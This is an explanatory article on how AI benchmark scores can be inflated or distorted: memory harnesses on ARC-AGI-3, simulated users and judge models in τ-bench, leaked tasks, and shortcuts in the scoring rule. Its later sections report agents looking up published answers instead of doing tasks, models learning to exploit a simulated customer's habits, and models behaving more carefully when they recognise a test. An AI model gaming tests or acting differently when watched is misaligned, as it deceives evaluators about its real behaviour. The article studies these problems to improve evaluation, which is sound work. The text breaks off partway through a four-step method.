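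Whether memory software should count towards a model's score is partly a matter of definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now reports the standard and adapter scores separately, which seems right because they have different uses. A company that plans to use Astra will have the provider's memory features, so the adapter score is closer to the performance it will get. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, including how well they choose what to write down.

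Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the best score under the standard harness still rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. Part of that improvement may come from Astra's notes. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that was only trying more combinations would have needed more actions than people.

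### Could models have trained on similar games?

The public games, recordings of people playing them and a description of the format have been available since the spring. A developer could have used them to make thousands of imitations, as the foundation thinks happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2. No published evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did so, but outsiders can't examine their training data.

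Direct memorisation of the public games probably explains little of the performance on them, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) gave Sol a workspace with files and Python and asked it to maintain a written description of each game's rules. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol completed every level of all 25 public games with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. When it also had to write a runnable model of each game and check it against past moves, it completed every level at a lower reasoning effort.

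Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games in the official harness. If it had memorised the solutions, it should have done much better there, because a memorised list of moves doesn't depend on notes or code. A vaguer familiarity with the games could still have helped once Sol could record its progress. Rodionov points out that Sol is newer than the games and that nobody has tested his system on the private ones, so he claims only that it has saturated the public set.

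Other results on the public set are less informative. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues also had models write each game's rules as a program, but they reran the games on which a model had scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning effort, and kept the better result.

The competition provides better evidence about leakage, because the fully private games never go to a commercial provider. It shows that high scores are possible without a leak of the test games. According to Faisal, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents tested ideas with short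 series of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files.

However, competitors build their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so these scores may reflect domain-specific overfitting. One submission that Frieder describes used weights from reinforcement learning, and practice on similar games may have helped it. Frieder credits the results to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

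ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private games to look for signs of overfitting, but the gap is hard to interpret because its documents disagree about which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult. In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects models to score lower on them. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones under the official harness. This gap could arise because the private games are harder, but also because Sol had some familiarity with the public ones.

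The low scores of small models are modest evidence that training on imitations of the benchmark is not the main cause of higher scores. Claude Haiku 5.5 came out seven months after the benchmark and scored 2.8%, although Anthropic could have trained it on imitations as easily as it could have trained Fable 5.2. But a small model might learn less from such training, or Anthropic might not have given Haiku any.

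Better models and better memory clearly both contributed, though practice on similar games may account for some of the models' contribution. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, but thinks the key question is how robust that ability is. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this, because all its games share one format and their rules and goals are fixed. A tester could learn more by giving Astra and first-time human players new games that don't use coloured grids or the same few keys. If Astra did much worse than the people, practice with the format would be a likely explanation for its earlier success.

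## Can simulated users and judge models be trusted?

Ordinary software can run and score ARC-AGI-3's games, but a test of customer service needs someone to play the customer. Hiring people for every run is slow and expensive, so most testers use a simulated user, and many also use a judge model to score the conversation. Either can distort the score, even in a scenario that no model has seen.

### How τ-bench works

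*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It sets up an online shop, with a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a similar airline. The tested model gets a written policy and 15 tools for reading and changing the shop's records, but it can't see the simulated customer's instructions.

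In one task, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. Under her hidden instructions, if she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief". The tested model has to discover all this in conversation, tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then process the return.

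When the conversation ends, software computes the score:

reward = a × b

Here a is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and b is 1 if the model's messages contain the required information, in this case "54.04" and "41.64". Each is 0 otherwise. The wording of the conversation doesn't otherwise matter.

This check only works if each task has a single correct outcome. If Mei's instructions didn't say how she wanted her money back, the simulated user might name a different card in each run, and a correct refund could fail. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times to find such ambiguities. The check can still pass a conversation that breaks the policy. If a model returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, the database ends up the same as if it had asked.

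In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the 115 retail tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks.

### When the customer can act too

Mei can only talk, but *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose simulated customers also have a simulated phone, with 30 functions for checking and changing its settings. The tested model can change the customer's account but must ask the customer to switch off airplane mode.

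A program builds these tasks by combining faults. Each fault comes with a step that causes it, a step that fixes it and a check that the phone works afterwards. The combinations give 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

GPT-4.1 passed 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from working through another person, Barres and colleagues also let the models operate the phone themselves. GPT-4.1 then scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25. Some of that gain could come from removing the simulated user's mistakes.

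Annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer, and found that it made mistakes in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most of the mistakes were harmless, but in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones, a mistake made the task impossible, so even a perfect model would have failed.

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the phone, because software determines what the customer can see and do. That is plausible for errors in general, but the evidence on fatal errors is weaker, since they occurred in three of 50 conversations in telecom and six in retail.

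The current version, τ³-bench, dates from March 18, 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, it adds spoken conversations, corrections to the older tasks and a banking domain where the model must search 698 internal documents. For the banking tasks, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports a best score of 25.5% at launch, from GPT-5.2, and a later score of 37.4% from GPT-5.5. At the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the older domains. According to Sierra, the best score in the spoken version rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text.

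### The same model with a different customer

A τ-bench score also depends on which language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on all 115 retail tasks with four simulated users. GPT-4o passed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. These are averages of three runs, and the gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real.

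Sonnet 4.5 may simply be better at playing a customer. But it is also newer than τ-bench, and Seshadri and colleagues can't rule out that it saw the tasks in training. Leaked tasks can therefore affect a score through the simulated user, even if the tested model never saw them.

Published scores are hard to compare for the same reason. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to simulate the customer, while *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, used Claude Opus 4.6. A five-point gap between a model tested in one paper and a model tested in the other could be due entirely to the different simulated customers.

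Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, checked whether simulated users follow their instructions. They kept GPT-5.5 as the tested model and had seven other models play the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria based on the customer's instructions, such as not giving an account number before the model asks for it. It then graded every conversation. The simulated user's fidelity is the share of conversations in which it met all the criteria:

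| Simulated user | Tasks GPT-5.5 passed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

Changing the simulated customer moved GPT-5.5's score by 15.2 points. On the banking tasks alone, the range was only 4.6 points, still far more than the 0.8 points between first and third place on Artificial Analysis' list.

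Fidelity is a strict measure because one lapse fails the whole conversation. If lapses are independent, a simulated user that meets each of six criteria in 97% of conversations would score only 83% (0.97⁶).

Simulated users' most common lapse was telling the model too much too soon. In one telecom conversation, the customer opened with a name and phone number that the model was supposed to ask for. Such disclosures lowered the pass rate by only about 4 points on average, but when GPT-5.5 passed a task with a customer who had disclosed too much, it made about one fewer tool call than it otherwise did. In the bicycle-hire scenario, a customer who starts by mentioning the snapped chain and her call at eleven gives the model the same facts as the multiple-choice version does, so the test can't show whether the model would have asked for them.

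Of the conversations that GPT-5.5 passed, 24.4% contained some breach of the customer's instructions. The true figure may be higher, because the judge missed some breaches. Software found 54 telecom conversations in which the customer never took a required action, but Claude had judged that 23 of them met every criterion. Claude had also written those criteria, and only one researcher checked a sample by hand.

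Jain and Sandhu point out that fidelity doesn't guarantee realism, since a simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still not talk like a real customer.

### Simulated users compared with people

To test how realistic simulated users are, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They chose 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty, three at each success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% over five runs with GPT-4o as both the tested model and the simulated user. Each person did four of the tasks, with GPT-4o again as the tested model.

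With simulated users, GPT-4o's average on these 18 tasks is 50% by design. With the American participants it was 45.2%, which looks close, but the average hides larger errors in both directions. On the tasks that GPT-4o had never passed with a simulated user, it passed 30.8% of the time with people. On those it had passed 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues summarise such differences as a calibration error:

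calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For the American participants, it was 15.1 points.

Some of that error probably comes from the way the researchers sorted the tasks. If GPT-4o passes a task 30% of the time on average, it has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵), which would put the task in the hardest group. GPT-4o would then do better on it in later conversations, even if people behaved exactly like the simulated user. A second set of simulated runs would have shown how large this effect is. The effect doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because chance could just as easily have raised that figure. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could make a big difference.

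The comparison between groups of people avoids this problem:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not significant. The researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so they can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences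 between the groups. The simulated average of 50% is about right for one group of Americans and 11 points too high for the other.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 451 people with 31 simulated users. The people played the customer across all 165 retail and airline tasks, with three people per task. GPT-5.2, the tested model, passed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated users were easier customers than the people were, and with the easiest ones GPT-5.2 passed 77.8%.

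The simulated users were more polite, wrote longer messages and complained less. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0%. For each such habit, Zhou and colleagues calculated a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulated user's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o's similarity is about 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The researchers averaged these scores within four areas of behaviour, then combined them into an index with a calibration score and a score for how well the simulated user's ratings matched people's. Groups of people scored 92.7 on this index when compared with one another, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

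More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. GPT-5 scored 72.4 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored 72.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate people or users scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in their study. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A different prompt might have worked better.

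The index compares only average rates, so a simulated customer that is polite in exactly 15.3% of its messages gets full marks for politeness, even if it is polite where a real customer would complain.

People in both studies were also role-playing, which may have caused some of their errors. Someone paid to return an imaginary water bottle may forget about the office chair, whereas a real customer knows what she bought. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users.

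*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by collecting 1,000 conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes, then giving simulated users the same tasks. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 as a generic user and 2,102 with a persona that fitted the task. Simulated users also gave more positive feedback and more background information. The study included only conversations with at least four user messages, so people who gave up early are missing. That probably makes real users look more patient than they are, but simulated users were still easier to deal with.

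### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that a model's performance on its own can be a poor guide to how well it helps people. In their randomised study, members of the public read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used a language model, while a control group used any other sources they liked.

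The models usually identified a relevant condition when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified one much less often, and did no better than the control group. The researchers also tested the models with simulated patients, but those results didn't predict how well people would do.

This is more serious than a score that is a few points too high. A model may be able to identify a condition from its symptoms, but the patient has to mention the right symptoms and recognise the right answer among the model's suggestions. A simulated patient who reliably does both avoids the mistakes that people make at these steps.

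### Database checks and people's verdicts

Even with a realistic customer, a score is fair only if it correctly reflects whether the conversation succeeded. τ-bench determines success by comparing databases, which is fast and doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Zhou and colleagues compared its results with the judgments of the people who had played the customer.

People's judgments of success were almost unrelated to the database check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and 67% of those that passed. They judged the other 33% of passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful.

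The database check is still useful, because a customer can't see the database. She may leave happy because the model told her that 30 euros were on their way when it had entered 3. She may also be unhappy with a correct refusal. A shop would want to know whether the records are right, which the check measures, as well as whether the customer thinks she got what she wanted.

The check can also be wrong. *MAD-OPD* reports that the τ²-bench software now includes more than 75 fixes to the 165 retail and airline tasks. Zhou and colleagues used the older version, so some conversations that the check marked as failed but people considered successful may have been successful.

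### How reliable are judge models?

Testers often ask a judge model to rate qualities that no database records, such as whether an explanation was clear or a reply was natural. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 filled in the same questionnaire as the people. It rated the tested model's human-likeness higher than they did, by 55% of the length of the scale, and also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the model again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

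*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested judge models on UPHELD, a collection of 800 dialogues written by professional scriptwriters. The dialogues average 11 turns and cover everyday tasks such as cancelling a subscription or choosing a phone. Language models read each dialogue up to some point and wrote the next turn. Five annotators then rated how closely that turn matched the scriptwriter's in content and style, and whether it was reasonable.

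The table shows how strongly several automatic measures correlated with the annotators' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Measure | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Judge model, yes or no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Judge model, five-point scale | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Judge model, five-point scale with explanation | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Similarity of meaning, calculated by software | 0.58 | 0.41 |
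| Combination of measures (random forest) | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Asking the judge to explain its judgments usually reduced its agreement with people. The combination did best on UPHELD, but its correlations fell to between 0.04 and 0.32 on two other collections of dialogues, so it had mainly learned the peculiarities of UPHELD. A simpler combination transferred to them much better.

These results may understate how well judge models can perform. Subasic and colleagues describe their judges as "reference-free", and a judge that isn't given the scriptwriter's turn can't measure how closely another turn matches it. But the judges did even worse when given the same instructions as the annotators.

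The five annotators also disagreed with one another, and all gave the same rating in only about a quarter of cases. The yes-or-no judge matched the annotators' verdict 93% of the time when all five agreed, but 75.5% when only two agreed. For the five-point judge, the figures were 63% and 34%. Judge models are therefore least reliable where people also find the decision difficult, and some of their apparent error comes from disagreement among people.

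Judge models do better on narrow questions. In *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of basic conversational skills, the judge decides whether a reply does the right kind of thing, such as repeating an answer when the user asks for it again. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95% of 60 replies. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, had Claude Opus 5 answer questions with yes, partly or no. Its answers matched the majority of five experts in 89.3% of 140 cases, while the experts agreed with one another 77 to 88% of the time.

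That last comparison favors the judge, because a majority of five experts is less erratic than any one expert. Comparing each expert with the majority of the other four would have been fairer. Still, agreement with people is much weaker for open-ended ratings. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 rated 50 pieces of dialogue for style and for the speaker's intention, and its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.35 and 0.34.

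For the bicycle-hire scenario, software can check that 30 euros are in the accounts and that the tested model opened the call log before paying. A judge model can probably be trusted to identify whether the tested model told the customer how much she would get. If the tester wants a score for empathy, people should rate a sample of the same conversations first, and the tester should report how often the raters agree with the judge and with each other.

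### Which claims need real people?

Simulating users has clear advantages. Barres and colleagues could run all 279 tasks in their three domains once for about 40 dollars. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, people took about ten minutes per conversation, so 279 conversations would take more than 40 hours. A tester can also use the same customer instructions to test every model, repeat the test after each software change, and try rare or unpleasant situations without bothering anyone.

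Simulated customers who are easy to deal with might also do little harm to a comparison between models. If polite, talkative customers raise every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

That second step matters because there is little evidence on rankings. Seshadri and colleagues tested only GPT-4o with people, and Zhou and colleagues only GPT-5.2, so neither study shows whether people and simulated users would rank several models in the same order. The rankings might differ, because a model that rarely asks questions loses little with a customer who volunteers everything but could do much worse with one who doesn't.

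Simulated users can show that a model is able to apply a policy and change the right records when the customer cooperates. They can also reveal a large difference between two models tested with the same simulated customer. Testers need real people to establish what share of customers a model will help, whether those customers will be satisfied, and whether the model serves speakers of different dialects equally well. For medical advice, testers have to find out what people decide after the conversation, because that determines whether they get the right care.

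A new scenario doesn't remove the need for this check. It reduces the leaked share c to zero in the formula for an inflated score, p + c·r·(1 − p), but the success rate p can still depend on who plays the customer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the success rate was up to 14 points higher with simulated users than with people, and such a gap could exist without any leak.

If the tester replaces the bicycle shop with the boatyard and its tide table, the prices and rules are new to every model, but the same language model still plays the customer. If it was polite, patient and quick to reveal the broken chain, it will probably be just as quick to mention the tide. Training against that simulated user could widen the gap between a model's results with simulated and real customers, since the model would learn to rely on help that real customers don't give.

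## How can an interactive benchmark still leak?

Models can memorise a static benchmark. Xuan and colleagues call the interactive equivalent policy-gaming, where a model's "policy" is how it chooses its next action. A model could game the bicycle-hire test without knowing that the answer is 30 euros if it had learned that the simulated customer always reveals the key fact at the second question, or that the tester's scenarios usually end in a refund. It can learn such patterns from published tasks, the simulated user, the scoring rule or practice in similar environments. A model with web access can also come across the answers during the test.

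### Published tasks

One of the clearest leaks on τ-bench came from the benchmark's own software. Its official repository included a "few-shot" agent, whose prompt contains worked examples to imitate. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that some of these examples were real test tasks (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). They noticed only after running and paying for the tests, when they used a language model to search the logs, and they discarded the results. A search of the models' training data would not have found this leak, because the test tasks were in the agent's prompt.

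Some researchers openly train on published tasks. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, trained on τ-bench's 50 public airline tasks and tested on the same tasks with new dialogues. The paper calls this a "seen-task" setting and keeps the training and test tasks separate for retail. But its overall τ-bench score averages the two domains, so seen tasks count for half of it.

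Replacing published tasks is fairly cheap. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a method that samples new sequences of tool calls and uses a language model to check that they are plausible. Generating 278 new tasks for τ²-bench's three domains, the same number as in the original, cost $725, or about $2.60 each. Testing models on them cost another $520. However, the new tasks use the same tools and domains, so they don't test whether a model can handle an unfamiliar business.

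### The habits of a simulated user

Simulated users are more predictable than people, and a model can learn to exploit that. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the customer's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other, and changed nothing else.

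The copy with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training, and earlier. It also kept its high scores on τ²-bench when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the copy's retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other copy's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first.

Zeng and colleagues think the first copy learned phrasings that drew helpful answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 in particular. The scores alone can't confirm this, but a tester who used only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have missed the decline.

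Benchmarks can counter this by testing agents with several simulated users, preferably ones that developers haven't trained against. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduces a small simulated user trained on human conversations and on 13 realistic behaviours. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine other simulated users. All nine were language models, so the result doesn't show how the agents would do with people.

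Each extra simulated user requires another full set of conversations. To limit the cost, *UserProxyBench* proposes a minimum standard for how reliably a simulated user follows its instructions, so testers can choose the cheapest model that meets it.

### Shortcuts in the scoring rule

τ-bench mainly checks the final database, so a model can sometimes pass by doing nothing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that many tasks in the benchmark's successor require the model to refuse a request that breaks the policy. The database stays unchanged whether the model correctly refuses or doesn't respond at all.

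*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that prints all the data passes 40% and 9.6% respectively, because some tasks only require the reply to contain a short string such as "4".

In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than an agent that did nothing would have passed. Models compare even worse when they have to pass a task several times in a row, because an agent that does nothing passes the same tasks every time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, estimated how often 13 models would pass an airline task five times in a row. The average was 20.8%, a little over half the pass rate of an agent that does nothing, if both studies used the same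 tasks.

None of this shows that a model has used the shortcut, but training a model on this scoring rule would reward it for refusing too readily.

The rest of the check seems sound. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the score correctly fell from 1 to 0 when a successful τ-bench conversation was replayed with one database entry changed. It also reports that an empty conversation passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

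A benchmark's makers can easily detect this problem by running an agent that does nothing. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes this check, and the idle agent passed none of its 397 tasks. Fixing a benchmark that fails the check takes more work. Its makers can pair every request the model should refuse with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and give credit only if the model handles both correctly. In the bicycle shop, one customer would report the broken chain on the same day and the other the next morning. The tester then has to write and check about twice as many scenarios for each point on the scale.

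### Practice in similar environments

A developer can also raise a score without using any test tasks, by training a model in environments like the one in the test. Zeng and colleagues had language models invent more than 2,000 small businesses and other organisations, each with its own policy, database and tools. They covered eight fields, including retail, travel and telecom support, and provided about 20,000 training tasks. The table shows how Qwen3-32B's success rate on τ²-bench changed:

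| Stage of training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 53.3% | 42.0% | 26.9% | 40.7% |
| After about 3,000 example conversations | 65.3% | 50.8% | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 85.1% | 64.7% | 88.6% | 79.5% |

Like training on look-alike puzzles for ARC-AGI, this training raised p, the model's true success rate on this kind of task. The new score is good evidence that the model can follow a written policy in a simulated business, but weak evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar kind of work, because the model had practised in the fields that τ²-bench covers.

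The final score is close to the 80.0% that Zeng and colleagues list for GPT-5, but GPT-4.1 played the customer for GPT-5, while the trained model was tested with DeepSeek-V3.2, the same customer it had practised with. Zeng and colleagues did use the more varied temperature for this training, which probably reduced the problem.

Testing a model in environments less like the one it was trained in helps show how general its new skills are. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), a model trained in one simulated customer-support environment improved by 7.4% on τ²-bench's retail tasks. It also improved on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks, such as grading coursework and managing servers, across 32 applications. The Toolathlon result is better evidence of general skill because those tasks have less in common with customer support.

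To prevent this kind of practice, testers have to keep whole environments private, including the policy and tools, which takes much more work than writing new tasks. Public environments are already scarce, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* gives this shortage as the reason for training in one environment at a time and testing in the others. Private environments are also hard to keep private, because a commercial model's provider receives every conversation in the test.

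### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers even if it never saw them in training. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the published answer. Some agents evidently recognised the benchmark, because they searched for it instead of doing the task.

In revised system cards, which describe its models and their tests, Anthropic reported similar cases on BrowseComp, the older web-search benchmark that LiveBrowseComp re-examined. In the runs where several agents worked together, an improved check flagged 11 "unintended solutions" by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic blocked the sources and ran those questions again. Opus still answered eight correctly, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

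The check also flagged 11 answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic, Sonnet answered five of these questions correctly without the leaks, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

In the best single-agent runs, the improved check found three answers by Opus and nine by Sonnet that the original check had missed. Anthropic marked all 12 as wrong without rerunning the questions. This may have lowered the scores too far, since the models had answered 13 of the 22 flagged questions in the other runs correctly without the leaked material.

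These leaks affected about 1% of the questions, although the improved check could also have missed some. One model could answer many BrowseComp questions without a search tool, so knowledge from training seems to be a bigger problem on that benchmark.

Blocking sources works only if the tester keeps the blocklist up to date as people copy the answers to new pages. A long blocklist can also exclude pages that a model could legitimately use. Running the test on a saved copy of part of the web would prevent new leaks, but the copy would soon be out of date, and the test would no longer measure how a model handles the live web.

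### Audits of trajectories

Testers can often spot gaming by reading the trajectories, starting with any that seem too short. In the bicycle-hire scenario, a model has to ask at least two questions and open the call log to establish the facts. If it pays the 30 euros straight away, it may have seen the scenario before, but it may also have guessed, or the simulated customer may have told it everything in the first message.

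*MultiVerse* includes an audit of this kind. In 4,736 attempts at tasks designed for several turns, the conversation ended after one. The researchers read a sample of 100 and found that the agent had made no substantive request for information in 99. This suggests that most of these conversations ended early because the agent didn't ask for information, not because the simulated user failed to answer.

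Kirgis and colleagues audited τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Judge models without access to the official scores then read the conversations and assessed whether each result should have counted as correct. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated user ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

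Without the faulty tasks, the average rate of passing five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty tasks must therefore have been about 1.6%. A tester could use such tasks to look for leaks, since a model that repeatedly passes a task whose answer key contradicts the policy may have seen the key. OpenAI found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified.

Audits are expensive because a judge model may have to read million-token logs several times, and people need to check a sample of its decisions. Outside auditors also need the logs, but publishing them can leak the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues recommend giving independent evaluators controlled access instead.

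Audits can miss serious errors too. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the leaky τ-bench agent but kept their results for a general-purpose one. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) later found that τ-bench had graded only about half of that agent's conversations, because the others ended in a way that didn't trigger scoring. The leaderboard counted the ungraded conversations as failures.

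### When a model recognises the test

Recognising a test doesn't usually help a model solve a puzzle, unless the model then looks up the answer. Recognition matters much more in a test of conduct, which is meant to show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model refunds pushy customers without opening the call log. If the model realises the customer is simulated, it may open the log every time, even though it would be less careful in a real shop.

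*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted evaluation awareness, where the model mentions being tested in its reasoning or replies, from prompted awareness, which is its ability to tell tests from real use when asked. The study warns that some awareness may be unavoidable because developers probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that testers care about, so the scenario itself can reveal that it is a test.

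*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) measured how often this happens with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation was a test. Other monitors looked for reasoning about being tested, or about how someone would oversee or grade the model ("metagaming").

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
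|---|---|---|
| Detector identifies a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons that it is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (tests of conduct) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight or grading | 61.9–76.0% (tests of conduct) | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. Its few false alarms in real conversations came largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The first row therefore shows how easy these tests are to identify, but not how often GPT-5.2 considered whether it was being tested without being asked.

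Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers that read models' internal activations could separate test prompts from real ones, although the models seldom said they were being tested. But the classifiers could have detected differences in subject or style, so the result doesn't prove that the models were aware of being tested.

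*EvalDetectBench* (2026) has a similar problem. Its 746 transcripts are 315 chats and 98 agent tasks from tests, and 188 chats and 145 coding sessions or other agent tasks from real use. A detector that labeled every chat a test and everything else real would be right 62% of the time, so chats and agent tasks need separate scores.

Some developers now check before release whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. It did so more often in tests where users try to get around its safeguards, partly because it sometimes says that the user is trying to do this. The result is reassuring, but Beam could still recognize a test without saying so.

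### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to remove the signs of a test by starting from real conversations with ChatGPT. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
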